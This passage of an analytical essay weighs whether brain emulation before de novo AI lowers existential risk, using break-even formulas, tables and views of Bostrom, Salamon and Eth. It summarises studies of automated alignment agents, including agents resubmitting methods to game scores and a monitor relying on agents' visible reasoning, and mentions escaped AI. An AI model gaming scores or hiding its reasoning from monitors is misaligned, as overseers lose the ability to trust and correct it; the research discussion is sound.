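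Bostrom wrote this when there was little AI worth experimenting on. Much safety research now consists of training a model, measuring how often it misbehaves, changing the training and measuring again. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an AI agent that does this almost without human help. The agent reduced flattery, political bias and the success of some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training). Anthropic also reported that AI agents outperformed human researchers when working on how to train a strong model under a weaker one's supervision.

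*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) is the largest test of this approach so far. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, tried to fix ten kinds of misbehaviour in small openly available models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and seeking power. Five agents worked in parallel on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each agent would read the literature, propose a training method, train the model for about half an hour on one graphics processor and receive a score. It could also see what the other four had tried.

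The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and perfect behaviour the method closed, averaged over three to five public tests. The average was calculated so that the score was zero if even one test showed no improvement. A monitor rejected methods that copied a stronger model's behaviour or used test data. Methods that made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions did not count. The experimenters also kept one test for each problem hidden from the agents.

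The agents improved the models on all ten problems. According to Anthropic's own published summary, they closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the problem. The improvements carried over to the hidden tests and to models up to 4.7 times as large. They also mostly held up in Petri, an auditing tool designed to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers to propose methods, giving them up to eight hours per idea. On the seven problems the researchers chose, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The experimenters acknowledge that the comparison favors the agents. The researchers had one attempt with no revisions, whereas each agent result was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores.

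In a second experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, which had missed most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the model Anthropic released. It could only create training data, not invent new training methods.

The way the agents succeeded counts against Bostrom's picture of safety research, because feedback mattered more than insight in their work. They mostly refined techniques from published papers, and on sycophancy 98% of their methods were versions of the same one. Starting from an experienced researcher's idea made no detectable difference, and agents that explored a wider range of ideas did not do better. Sharing results seemed to help, although the experimenters tested that with only one run per condition.

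Emulations would gain little from thinking fast in this kind of work. At 100,000 times human speed, a half-hour training run would feel like nearly six years. One processor could finish about 8,800 such runs in a row in Bostrom's six months, no matter how fast the researchers thought. Harder problems would make this worse. Chen and colleagues expect that some failures will appear only when an AI works on its own for days, and that observing them reliably will take many long runs. They worry that safety will therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. Bostrom instead expected AI development to depend on experiments and safety work to depend on thought.

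But the study covers only failures that people already know how to measure. "Well-characterized" in its title describes them more fairly than the bolder title of a version on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Some failures have no benchmark because they are new, or too rare in today's models for anyone to have built one. The experimenters also did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

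Bowkis and colleagues argue that the remaining work is the dangerous part, and that human judgement is systematically flawed on tasks of this kind. Researchers cannot test a powerful AI by putting it in a position to do serious harm, so they have to judge from indirect evidence how it would behave. Most sciences correct bad judgement through experiment. Physicists, for example, believed that light travelled through an invisible medium until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon the idea. A team that wrongly declared a superintelligence safe might get no chance to correct its mistake.

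This supports Bostrom's view that people have to get the control problem right the first time, but it doesn't show that they could do so just by thinking for longer. Nineteenth-century physicists had decades and plenty of talent, but they changed their minds only after both a surprising measurement and a new theory. Emulations with 50,000 years and very little new data might find the right theory, or they might spend that time building on a mistake.

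Copies of one person would tend to make the same errors. Bowkis and colleagues make this point about AI researchers with the same training, and add that anyone who treats their findings as independent will be far too confident. Suppose that each of ten safety checks would miss a dangerous AI 30% of the time. If the checks were independent, the chance that all ten missed it would be about six in a million. If there were a 5% chance that the checks all relied on a false assumption that made them miss the AI, the chance that all ten missed it would be at least 5%. A thousand copies of the researcher who made the assumption would do little to expose it, so a project would do better to copy many people who disagree with each other.

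Developers have also learned things from experience that their tests missed. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic reported that its pre-release checks had shown no sign of misalignment that severe, and it then added tests for the behaviour. An emulation project could learn this way only by running real AI systems for a long time, at a level where their failures were survivable. Several calendar years at moderate speed would therefore probably help it more than a few months at enormous speed.

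### Emulations compared with AI workers

The agents in these experiments are also a reason to expect a smaller r, because q already reflects the help such agents give to safety research. Chen and colleagues estimated that an agent cost about $4 an hour, and they paid their human researchers $150 an hour. On work with a clear score, emulations would be competing with agents that are fast, cheap and already good at the job.

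AI workers already supply some of the fast oversight that Salamon hoped to get from emulations. The researchers had an AI monitor read the records of all 1,601 methods that the agents tried. It found cheating in 39 of them, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because the agents tended to reveal their intentions in their written reasoning, but future models might not.

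Emulations would help more with research that can't be scored. Bowkis and colleagues expect AIs doing research to make mistakes that no person would make and that reviewers don't know to look for. Training AIs on human approval also leaves behind the errors that people are least likely to notice. An emulated scientist would make familiar human mistakes, and nobody would have trained her to seem right. If the copy were accurate, she would also have no inhuman goals to hide.

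So emulations could reduce mistaken launches mainly by checking and interpreting the work of AI researchers, where trust matters more than speed. This contribution might be large if AI workers turn out to be untrustworthy, but it is smaller than the one Bostrom and Salamon had in mind, supplying thousands of years of safety research that nobody else could provide.

### Rivals and spare computers

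A lead prevents careless launches only while it lasts, so it matters whether emulations would compete less over AI than people do. Bostrom describes a simple model of an AI race in which each team chooses how many precautions to take, and every precaution slows it down. If the teams are equally able, the one that takes the fewest precautions wins, so each team does best by taking slightly fewer than the others, until none takes any. The danger falls if differences in ability matter more than precautions, if there are fewer teams, or if each team would be reasonably content for another to win.

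Emulation could reduce the number of teams competing to build AI and how much they have at stake. Copies of a few people might share most of their aims, and a single clan of copies would have no rivals, though that would bring the risk of tyranny. Salamon also expects rules prepared in advance to make coordination easier. A world that had learned to track illegal copies would also have practice monitoring large computers, which it would need to do to catch a secret AI project. Because emulated workers could do many of the jobs people want AI for, there might be less hurry to build it. But faster economic growth would leave more money for AI research, even if it received a smaller share.

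A world of emulations could also make AI more dangerous. Many rival groups, all thinking at high speed, might race to build AI, and in Bostrom's model more teams mean more risk. The emulations would also have built an enormous stock of fast computers to run on. An escaped AI would therefore need fewer machines to become powerful, and a small, careless project could afford computing power that only a large one can afford today. If these effects were strong enough, r would be negative.

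### How reliable the lead has to be

Most of the benefit thus depends on whether the front-runner keeps its lead. Return to the case where q is 20%, p1 is 10% and p2 has to be below 11.1%, and suppose that p2 is 5% if the front-runner keeps its lead and 20% if it doesn't. All these figures are illustrative. If k is the chance that it keeps the lead, then

p2 = k × 5% + (1 − k) × 20%

which is below 11.1% only if k is above 59%. Emulation-first then needs a front-runner that is somewhat more likely than not to keep its lead.

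Keeping the lead in the relevant sense means that it is long enough for useful experiments, that nobody steals it, and that the front-runner uses it for safety rather than to get rich or seize power. If each of these had an 80% chance, given the ones before it, all three would hold only 51% of the time. Each would need a chance of about 84% to reach 59%.

The front-runner must keep its lead more often if losing it makes matters worse than they would have been without emulations. With fast rivals and abundant computers, p2 might be 30% after a lost lead, and the front-runner would then have to keep its lead 76% of the time. The requirement also rises if a secure lead reduces risk less than hoped. If most of the danger came from mistaken launches that extra thinking could not prevent, p2 might be 10% even with the lead intact. If p2 were 20% after a lost lead, the front-runner would then have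 to keep its lead 89% of the time.

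## How sensitive the verdict is to the estimates

Suppose, for illustration, that going straight to AI carries a 20% risk, that the emulation transition carries a 10% risk, and that emulations halve the later AI risk. Emulation-first then has a total risk of 19%, one percentage point lower than going straight to AI. If the emulation transition carries a 12% risk instead, the total rises to 20.8%, and emulation-first becomes the riskier path. The total is also 20.8% if the emulation risk stays at 10% but emulations cut the AI risk by only 40%. Nobody could tell a 10% risk of something unprecedented from a 12% one, so a person with these estimates can't really say which path is safer.

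Someone who puts the risk of going straight to AI at 40%, and agrees about everything else, gets a much firmer verdict. Emulation-first then wins by 12 percentage points, and would still win by more than eight after either of those changes. How much one can trust the comparison depends on how far the estimates are from the break-even point and whether one has combined them correctly.

### Changing one estimate at a time

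Each row of the table changes one estimate from the first set of figures. Gains from emulation-first are in percentage points, and a minus sign means AI-first is safer.

| Estimate and starting value | Break-even value | Gain at a lower value | Gain at a higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of going straight to AI (q), 20% | 18.2% | −4.5 at 10% | +12.0 at 40% |
| Risk of the emulation transition (p1), 10% | 11.1% | +5.5 at 5% | −8.0 at 20% |
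| Cut in the later AI risk (r), 50% | 44.4% | −3.5 at 25% | +5.5 at 75% |

Emulation-first would no longer be the safer path if the estimate of AI risk, q, were two percentage points lower. In the latest AI Impacts survey, the researchers' mean answer was 18.3% and their median was 10%. Emulation-first would be safer by less than a tenth of a point using the mean, but riskier by 4.5 points using the median. For someone who took q straight from the survey, the verdict could therefore depend on which average they used, a choice that has nothing to do with emulation.

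When p1 and p2, the risk of the later AI transition, are both small, an extra point of either raises total risk by almost the same amount. The increase from p1 is slightly less than a point because, in a few of the added cases of failure, the AI transition would have failed anyway. The increase from p2 is also slightly less than a point, since in a few cases the emulation transition fails first and the AI transition never happens. In the starting example both increases are exactly 0.9 of a point, so making either transition one point safer reduces total risk equally.

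This symmetry disappears for pessimists. If p1 is 5% and p2 is 60%, an extra percentage point of p1 adds only 0.4 points to the total risk, while an extra point of p2 adds 0.95. A pessimist should therefore care much more about estimating p2 accurately.

The effect of an error in r on total risk is proportional to q. Overestimating the cut by ten percentage points means underestimating total risk by 1.8 points if q is 20%, and by 7.2 points if q is 80%. Pessimists about AI can still tolerate the error, because they need only a small cut for starting with emulation to be less risky.

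The result of changing one estimate also depends on which others are held fixed. In the table, raising q to 40% leaves the cut at 50%, so p2 rises to 20%. If p2 stayed at 10% instead, emulation-first's advantage would be 21 points rather than 12. Holding p2 fixed makes sense if emulated researchers could bring the danger down to about the same level however hard the control problem was. If a harder problem would be harder for emulations too, it makes more sense to hold the cut fixed or lower it.

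Small errors in the estimates can together reverse the verdict. If q is really 19%, p1 is 10.5% and emulations cut the AI risk by 47%, emulation-first falls behind by about half a percentage point, although any one of these corrections alone would leave it ahead by about half a point. A one-point lead would also disappear if the transitions were a little over six years apart and the yearly hazard between them were 0.2%.

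The values in the table, including the starting ones, give 27 combinations, and emulation-first wins 15 of them. Of the nine cases at each value of q, it wins eight when q is 40%, five when q is 20% and two when q is 10%. The counts are the same when p1 is 5%, 10% and 20%, respectively, because the required reduction depends on the ratio of the two risks' odds, so doubling one risk has roughly the same effect as halving the other. The cut in AI risk matters less over this range. Emulation-first wins three cases with a cut of 25%, and six with a cut of either 50% or 75%.

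### The risk among worlds that survive

p2 is the risk from AI only among worlds that have survived the emulation transition, and those worlds are not a random sample. Imagining today's world with emulations added and asking how dangerous AI would be there is a natural way to estimate p2, but it does not account for this selection.

Suppose our world is, as far as anyone can tell, equally likely to be careful or reckless. In a careful world, the emulation transition has a 2% risk and the later AI transition a 5% risk. In a reckless world, the risks are 30% and 60%. Putting the average risks, 16% and 32.5%, into the formula gives a total risk of 43.3%. The correct figure, the average of the two worlds' total risks, is 39.5%.

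Suppose there are 100 careful worlds and 100 reckless ones. Of the careful worlds, two fail at emulation and about five of the rest fail at AI. Of the reckless worlds, 30 fail at emulation and 42 of the rest fail at AI. In total, about 79 of the 200 worlds fail, or 39.5%. Among the 168 worlds that survive emulation, 98 careful and 70 reckless, the AI risk is 27.9%. This is well below 32.5%, the simple average of the two groups' AI risks, because a world that survives emulation is more likely to be a careful one.

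Multiplying the average risks can reverse the verdict. Suppose that going straight to AI carries an 8% risk in the careful world and a 76% risk in the reckless one, for an average of 42%. Emulation-first is safer in both worlds, with a total risk of 6.9% in the careful one and 72% in the reckless one, so its true average risk is also below 42%. But someone who multiplied the averages would get 43.3% and conclude that AI-first was safer.

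With two equally likely worlds, the error is the product of the distances of the two risks from their averages. The emulation risks lie 14 percentage points on either side of their average and the AI risks 27.5 points on either side of theirs, so the gap between the two totals is 14% × 27.5% = 3.85%. This product is the covariance of the two risks. It would be zero if knowing how dangerous one transition is would not help predict how dangerous the other is. That seems unlikely here, because many of the same governments and companies would have to manage both.

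Survival is fairly weak evidence of being in a careful world, though. The reckless worlds get through the emulation transition 70% of the time, so surviving it raises the chance of being in a careful world from 50% to 58%. If the two emulation risks had been 2% and 10%, the chance would have risen only to 52%. People who had lived through the transition would have better evidence, such as how many near misses there had been and whether anyone had kept to the treaties.

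The two risks could also be inversely related. A world might come through the emulation transition easily because its emulations were slow, expensive and few, which would also make them little use against a dangerous AI. If the easy emulation transition (2%) came with the dangerous AI transition (60%), and the hard one (30%) with the safe one (5%), the true total risk would be about 47%, and multiplying the averages would make emulation-first look safer than it is. Which effect is stronger depends on whether the emulation transition would be dangerous mainly because people were careless or because emulations were powerful.

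### Why average estimates mislead

The same problem affects the other estimates. Suppose AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to control. If it is easy, a direct AI transition and the emulation transition each carry a 5% risk, and emulations would halve the AI risk. If it is hard, a direct AI transition carries an 80% risk and the emulation transition 15%, and emulations would cut the AI risk by only a fifth.

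| | q | p1 | r | Gain from emulation-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy world | 5% | 5% | 50% | −2.4 |
| Hard world | 80% | 15% | 20% | +10.6 |
| Average of the two gains | | | | +4.1 |
| Gain calculated from averaged estimates | 42.5% | 10% | 35% | +7.6 |

Averaging the estimates first nearly doubles the apparent gain, mainly because the average cut in AI risk, 35%, gives the easy and hard worlds equal weight. But 80 of every 85 AI catastrophes happen in the hard world, where emulations prevent only a fifth of them. Weighting each world by its share of the catastrophes gives a cut of about 22%.

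Correcting only the cut gives a gain of 2.7 points, which is too low because the averages also exaggerate the harm from emulation. In the hard world, most of the cases that emulation ruins would have failed at AI anyway, so the extra danger of emulation there does less damage than it seems to.

Averaging the estimates can even favour emulation-first when it loses in every possible world. Suppose that in one world q is 10%, p1 is 10% and the cut is 60%, and that in another they are 70%, 20% and 5%. Emulation-first loses by 3.6 percentage points in the first world and by 3.2 in the second, but with the averages of 40%, 15% and 32.5% it wins by about two points. This happens because the averages make AI quite dangerous and emulations quite helpful, and neither world has both.

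If the three estimates vary independently, averaging each one first doesn't change the formula's result. But they may not be independent, because emulations might help least where AI is most dangerous. This seems likely if AI is hard to control in those worlds because nobody, however clever or fast, can find a reliable method. If it is hard because human researchers would run out of time, emulations could help most there.

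In the easy and hard example, emulation-first has the lower total risk if the chance of being in the hard world is above about 18%. That chance should be estimated only for worlds in which emulation could come first, since the order isn't in question in the others. In *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*, a LessWrong discussion of a workshop on AI strategy, one commenter argues that if AI is hard to build then safe AI is too, so humanity would have to rely on the period after emulation. If so, worlds with late AI are more likely to be hard ones. With three hard worlds for every easy one, emulation-first would lower total risk by 7.4 points. But the extra decades would also help safety research, and a system that is hard to build isn't obviously hard to control. If only one late world in ten were hard, emulation-first would raise total risk by about one point.

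### What the published verdicts imply

The existing comparisons of the two orders don't give figures for p1 and r, so we can only work out which ranges would be consistent with their conclusions.

Bostrom thinks the AI transition would probably be safer after emulation but finds the effect on total risk very unclear. In the formula's terms, he thinks r is probably positive but doesn't know whether it exceeds the required reduction. That is reasonable if q is near 20%. With p1 anywhere from 5% to 15%, the required reduction ranges from 21% to 71%, and most plausible guesses about how much emulations would help fall within that range. If q is 50%, the same range for p1 requires a reduction of only 5% to 18%, so it is harder to remain undecided. His verdict therefore suggests a moderate q, a wide range for p1, or serious doubts about how much emulations would help.

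Salamon thinks humanity's chances are probably better with emulation first. If q is 20%, this implies that emulations would probably cut the AI risk by more than 21% for a p1 of 5%, or more than 44% for a p1 of 10%. If q is 50%, the cuts would only need to exceed 5% and 11%. Her reasons, such as a longer lead and better coordination, mostly concern the later transition, so her verdict requires either a substantial cut or a fairly pessimistic view of going straight to AI. She ends by asking whether emulation-first is safer.

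In the 2009 Singularity Summit poll that Salamon reported, most participants shared her view that emulations would make the AI transition safer. This implies only that r is above zero, which Bostrom could also accept. Salamon gives no number of participants, question wording or probabilities, so the poll can't show how large a reduction in risk they expected.

Other people expect emulations to become the first superintelligence through repeated alteration and selection. Testing whether an altered brain is smarter takes time, because someone has to give it hard problems and wait, so overseers running at the same speed would have a good chance of keeping up. People who argue this way tend to conclude that developing emulations first is probably safer.

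This route may avoid a second transition to de novo AI, but the enhancement could itself go wrong. The same formula applies, with the enhancement risk in place of p2. If q is 20% and p1 is 10%, the enhancement risk has to be below 11%. If p1 is 5%, the limit is about 16%. Starting from a mind with human values makes such a low risk easier to believe, but the limit is still hard to meet over thousands of rounds of experiments on damaged copies.

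Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, also prefers emulation first. He thinks the later shift to de novo AI would be a much bigger risk than the shift to emulation, because brains tolerate small errors, psychologists already know how to look for antisocial tendencies, and the world already contains seven billion human-level minds, none of which has taken over. The last argument is weaker than it looks, since none of those seven billion could copy themselves.

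If Eth is right about the relative sizes of p1 and p2, emulation-first needs only a modest reduction in AI risk to be safer, because the first transition adds little risk compared with the second. Suppose p2 is five times p1. If p1 is 2% and p2 is 10%, the total risk is 11.8%, so emulation-first is safer if emulations have cut the AI risk by more than 15%. If p1 is 10% and p2 is 50%, the total is 55%, and a cut of more than 9% is enough.

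Eth argues that emulations would help because if a team of highly competent emulations could not build AI safely, biological humans would be even less likely to. This supports the claim that p2 is no higher than q, but not that it is much lower. A problem that neither team could solve contributes nothing to r.

Eth's argument also depends on which emulations exist. He expects people to choose ethical candidates for copying at first, but he acknowledges that markets would select the most profitable workers in the world the economist Robin Hanson describes in *The Age of Em*, where emulations do nearly all the work. Hanson expects those workers to be patient, rational and less prone to mistakes, which would help with AI safety, but Eth thinks fiercely competing firms might neglect safeguards they saw as luxuries. Depending on which effect was stronger, r could be large or negative.

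The only published figure close to an estimate for this comparison is for q. *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress* discusses a report by the Singularity Institute, an AI-risk organisation, on a workshop held after the 2011 Singularity Summit. According to one of the comments, the report put the chance of a "win" at about 14% if de novo AI came first. If everything else counts as an existential catastrophe, q is about 86%. The report acknowledged many shortcomings in how the group collected its opinions, and the commenter wondered whether a partial success would have counted as a win.

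With a q of 86%, emulations would need to cut the AI risk by only 2% to offset an emulation risk of 10%, and by 16% to offset one of 50%. Someone who accepts the workshop's figure would therefore need to believe that emulations are almost useless for AI safety, or catastrophically dangerous, to think AI-first was safer. (The group still advised against speeding up emulation technology, largely because of timing.)

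Two commenters in the discussion disagreed about r, and at least one of them was even more pessimistic than the workshop. One thought safety researchers would have a better chance in a race to control emulation, because they might need to win by only a small margin. The other replied that emulations would speed up the development of dangerous AI just as much, unless the safety researchers got ahead of everyone else, which he considered unlikely. With an illustrative q of 95% and p1 of 30%, the required reduction is only 2.3%, so he would have to be almost completely right for AI-first to be safer.

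| Source | Verdict | Figures given | What the verdict implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | AI transition probably safer, total very unclear | None for p1 or r | r may be on either side of the requirement, which is 21% to 71% if q is 20% and p1 is 5% to 15% |
| Salamon, talk | Emulation-first probably better | None | If q is 20%, r is probably above 21% (p1 at 5%) or 44% (p1 at 10%) |
| Poll reported by Salamon | Emulation allows a safer entrance to AGI | None | r is above zero |
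| Eth | Emulation-first preferable | None | p2 is well above p1; if it is five times p1, r has to exceed roughly 9% to 15% |
| Workshop quoted in *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress* | No verdict on total risk | 14% chance of a win if AI comes first | q is about 86%, so r has to exceed 2% if p1 is 10% |

These positions are surprisingly compatible. Someone who accepted everything in the table could think q was high, p1 low and r positive, and be unsure about the total only because they were unsure about r. The disagreement is mostly about how bad going straight to AI would be and whether it is safe to assume a small cut in that risk.

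"Probably safer" is also ambiguous, because a person who says it may mean safer in the more likely world, whereas the formula calculates total risk across both worlds. If there is a 30% chance of being in the hard world and a 70% chance of being in the easy one, AI-first is probably safer in that person's sense, since emulation-first loses by 2.4 points in the easy world. But emulation-first wins by 10.6 points in the hard world, so on average it reduces total risk by about 1.5 points.

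### Are there too many steps?

Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 27* notes that Bostrom's chapter uses many detailed lines of reasoning about hardware and emulation, and suggests that a warning about brittle arguments might apply to it. She doesn't develop the point, but it is serious. If a conclusion depends on five steps, each with an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is only 33%. With ten steps, it is 11%.

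Some arguments for emulation-first, such as the one from a front-runner's lead, are chains of this kind, but most don't rely on each other in this way. Fast overseers, clever researchers and better coordination would each lower the AI risk, and if one failed the others could still help.

Suppose there are ten such arguments, each with an 80% chance of being right, and each one that is right adds five percentage points to r, the reduction in AI risk. The chance that all ten are right is only 11%, but emulation-first doesn't need all ten, and the number it needs depends on q. If q is 50% and p1 is 10%, the required reduction is 11%, so three are enough, and the chance that at least three are right is above 99.9%. If q is 20% and p1 is still 10%, the required reduction is 44%, so at least nine have to be right, and the chance of that is 38%.

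The example treats the arguments as independent, which is too generous, because nearly all of them assume that emulations keep the motives of the people they copy. If that assumption had a 20% chance of being false, and the arguments that rely on it were worthless without it, no number of such arguments could raise confidence above 80%.

One reply to Grace's warning is that a break-even test doesn't need precise estimates, since a rough range may be enough to show which side of the break-even value one is on. Someone who puts q at 50% and p1 at 10%, and believes that emulations would cut the AI risk by between 20% and 60%, can be sure of the answer without a precise figure for r, because the whole range is above the break-even value of 11%.

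One can simplify the comparison further by asking only whether emulation-first saves more worlds than it destroys. If p1 is 10%, it does so when worlds where people would have failed to control AI but emulations would succeed are more than a ninth as likely as worlds where people would have succeeded unaided. Someone who thinks humanity has an 80% chance of managing AI unaided therefore has to ask whether there is at least a 9% chance that the control problem is too hard for us but not for emulations. (Any chance that emulations would spoil an AI transition that people would have handled has to come off the chance of a rescue.)

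This version has far fewer steps and rests on a question people can at least have an opinion about. But some verdicts are still sensitive to the estimates. The line moves with p1, the estimate with the least evidence behind it. If p1 is 20% instead of 10%, someone with a q of 50% needs a cut of 25% instead of 11%, and the bottom of their 20% to 60% range is no longer enough. For someone with a q of 20%, the same change raises the required cut from 44% to 100%. Knowing which side of the line one is on also requires averaging correctly over possible worlds. Someone on the favourable side in most worlds can still be on the wrong side overall if the losses in the others are large.

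Nobody's list of considerations is complete, and a missing one could favor either path. The size of the lead shows roughly how large a missing consideration would have to be to reverse the verdict. At a q of 20%, with the other estimates as in the first example, it would have to be worth a little over one point of total risk, and Bostrom mentions several that could plausibly be that large. At a q of 40%, it would have to be worth 12 points. A verdict against emulation first can be just as robust. Someone who thinks the emulation transition would be at least as dangerous as going straight to AI can ignore every argument about how emulations might help.

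## From a favourable comparison to a decision to speed up emulation

Someone could conclude that emulation-first is five percentage points safer than going straight to AI and still have good reason to oppose a programme to develop emulation sooner. The comparison shows which order is less dangerous, but nobody can choose the order directly. A programme can only change the chance of each, and it may have other effects, such as giving AI developers useful ideas.

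In *Superintelligence* (pp. 236–237), Bostrom supposes that AI is very hard to control, that emulations are much easier to control, and that it would therefore be better to reach machine intelligence through emulation. He argues that it still wouldn't follow that anyone should promote emulation. If emulation were going to come first anyway, for example, speeding it up would only leave less time to prepare.

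### When a push changes the order

In note 28, Bostrom says that speeding up emulation changes the order only if AI would otherwise arrive slightly before emulation. If emulation was already ahead, it just arrives earlier. If AI was far ahead, it still arrives first, and the extra research may even speed up AI.

Suppose, for illustration, that a programme could bring emulation forward by three years. In ten of 100 possible worlds, emulation would have come first anyway. In three, AI would have come first by less than three years, and in the other 87 by more. The programme changes the order in only three worlds. If emulation-first is five percentage points safer, the programme lowers total risk by 0.15 percentage points.

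In the ten worlds where emulation was already ahead, people would have three fewer years to prepare for it. There would also be less spare computing power for the first emulations to expand into, which should make the takeoff slower. If the lost preparation mattered more than the slower takeoff, and raised the total risk in those ten worlds by 1.5 points, the increase would cancel the whole gain from the three worlds where the order changed.

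Five points is probably too high for those three worlds. AI was close behind, so its developers would be nearly finished when the first emulations appeared. Unless governments delayed AI, the emulations would have little time to study the control problem or help negotiate a treaty. A general estimate of the advantage of emulation-first may be based on a gap of decades, but a push mostly creates worlds with a short gap. If the advantage in those worlds were only one point, the programme would lower total risk by 0.03 points.

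### Technology coupling

Bostrom uses "technology coupling", a term he credits to Shulman, for a predictable link between two technologies, where developing one strongly tends to lead to the other. The second may be a necessary step towards the first or an obvious next use of it. Speeding up a desirable technology makes no sense if it can only be reached through a much worse one, or if it would immediately produce a much worse one.

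Emulation may be coupled to AI in two ways. De novo AI would probably follow it, and neuromorphic AI, which borrows some of the brain's organisation without copying anyone's mind, might come before it.

Engineers might not need a theory of thinking to emulate a brain, but along the way they would collect enormous amounts of data about its wiring and greatly improve models of how networks of nerve cells behave. Bostrom thinks there is a good chance that someone would use this knowledge to build neuromorphic AI before anyone completed an emulation. AI researchers have borrowed from other fields before, when early work on nerve cells inspired artificial neural networks and behaviourist psychology inspired reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards. Neuroscientists still don't know how the brain stores structured information in memory, or whether the cortex, its outer layer,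 is built from one standard unit, and the answers could be useful to AI developers.

Bostrom expects neuromorphic AI to be less safe than de novo AI on average, though he accepts that some de novo designs would be worse than some neuromorphic ones. Engineers usually need to understand how something will work to build it from the ground up, but they can copy parts of a brain without that understanding. They could also emulate a brain without it, but neuromorphic AI would lack the human motives that an emulation starts with. Its strengths and weaknesses might not resemble a person's either, so experience with people would be a poor guide to what it could do.

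This argument is somewhat weaker now that developers train de novo AI instead of designing its reasoning, because such AI is little more transparent than neuromorphic AI. Neuromorphic AI could still increase the risk by arriving sooner or by adding abilities that current methods lack.

Eth describes the relationship between safety and resemblance to the brain as a J-shaped curve. Safety first falls as designs become more brain-like, because they get messier and harder to align with any chosen values. It then rises steeply near a full copy, which would have human values. A programme that got most of the way to emulation could therefore leave the world less safe than if it had never started.

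### How a by-product can outweigh the benefit

Suppose, for illustration, that the total risk is 25% if emulation comes first, 30% if de novo AI does and 40% if neuromorphic AI does. Suppose too that a programme doubles the chance of emulation coming first, but its research also helps neuromorphic AI.

| What comes first | Total risk | Chance without the programme | Chance with the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
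| Emulation | 25% | 5% | 10% |
| De novo AI | 30% | 85% | 75% |
| Neuromorphic AI | 40% | 10% | 15% |
| **Overall risk** | | **30.75%** | **31%** |

The programme raises overall risk by 0.25 percentage points, even though it makes emulation-first, the safest of the three, twice as likely. Moving five points of probability from de novo AI to emulation lowers overall risk by 0.25 points, but moving another five to neuromorphic AI raises it by 0.5.

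With these risks, a programme lowers overall risk only if it adds more than two percentage points to the chance of emulation for every point it adds to the chance of neuromorphic AI. If it raised the chance of emulation to 15% and that of neuromorphic AI to 14%, overall risk would fall slightly, to 30.65%. Eth favours speeding up emulation only if doing so makes emulation-first more likely, de novo AI less likely and neuromorphic AI no more likely. This stricter condition guarantees an improvement as long as emulation-first is the safest order, but a programme can lower the risk without meeting it.

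The result also depends on how much riskier neuromorphic AI is than de novo AI. If neuromorphic AI's total risk were below 35%, the programme in the table would lower overall risk. Suppose instead that a pessimist puts the risks at 60% for emulation, 80% for de novo AI and 85% for neuromorphic AI. The same programme would then lower overall risk by 0.75 percentage points, because neuromorphic AI can't be much riskier than de novo AI when de novo AI already looks very dangerous.

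But the table leaves out timing. If the research also made AI arrive sooner, and the lost preparation raised the risk of de novo AI from 30% to 30.5%, overall risk would rise by almost another 0.4 percentage points. A small effect on timing can outweigh a change in the order because it applies to every world where de novo AI still comes first.

### Scanning, modelling and probes

A funder could try to support only research that helps emulation more than AI. In note 26, Bostrom suggests that scanning technology is probably a better choice than computer models of nerve cells and networks. A good model of how a network computes might be useful in an AI straight away, whereas a better microscope mostly produces images. He doesn't think funding computer hardware would make much difference, because companies already have strong commercial reasons to improve it.

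Eth recommends a different tool, nanoscale neural probes, which would measure activity inside and between cells in a living brain. Nobody had built such probes when he wrote. He argues that scanning a dead brain can reveal only its structure, and that much of the brain's processing happens inside cells and at the connections between them, through around ten common chemical messengers and some 200 less common ones. He therefore doubts a 2008 Oxford roadmap that proposed combining automated scans with laboratory experiments on brain tissue.

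His case for probes is that emulation needs this detail and neuromorphic AI may not. Someone building neuromorphic AI could find a few general principles by other methods and fill the gaps with ordinary algorithms. Better probes would therefore help emulation catch up. He also thinks it would be bad for probes to lag far behind the rest of neuroscience, because neuromorphic AI would then have the advantage.

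Eth accepts that probes would also make neuromorphic AI more likely to arrive before de novo AI, but he thinks this matters less. Emulation and neuromorphic AI depend on similar technologies, so they would probably arrive close together, and a small speed-up could reverse their order. De novo AI depends on different research, so its date is likely to be further from theirs. If probes moved three percentage points of probability from neuromorphic AI to emulation and one from de novo AI to neuromorphic AI, overall risk would fall from 30.75% to 30.4%, given the risks in the table.

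This works only if neuromorphic AI and emulation both have a real chance of arriving before de novo AI. If de novo AI is decades ahead, it matters little which of the other two would have come second. Probes might also help neuromorphic AI more than Eth expects. Recordings from living cells could show how a brain changes as it learns, which a scan of a dead brain cannot show directly. That would be useful for emulation, but it may also make probes dangerous, because learning is what an AI developer would most like to copy.

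### The case that emulation research does harm

Some critics go further and argue that research aimed at emulation is harmful by default. Most of them object to what researchers would have to discover on the way, but think a finished emulation could be a great help against dangerous AI.

A brain has many parts and processes, and some are much easier to study than others. Researchers would learn to reproduce them one at a time, so years before they could copy a whole person, they could copy some of what makes people intelligent, such as the way a patch of cortex learns. AI developers could take those pieces, enlarge them and train them on useful tasks. The result would have some of the brain's abilities without a person's values. On this view, solving anywhere from 5% to 95% of the problem makes the world more dangerous, and only a nearly complete solution makes it safer.

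Suppose, for illustration, that a project has a 5% chance of finishing, which would lower total risk by ten percentage points, and a 45% chance of stopping after it has produced something AI developers can use, which would raise total risk by one point. The expected gain is 0.5 points and the expected loss is 0.45. If the chance of finishing were 4%, the expected loss would exceed the expected gain. This is why critics care so much about how hard the last part of the problem is.

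Supporters of emulation have suggested several ways to avoid the harm:

- **Using machine learning to fill gaps in the data.** This would make emulation easier, but it's simpler to train a component to be useful than to make it work as it did in one person's brain. Each gap filled this way could make the system more capable and less like the original.
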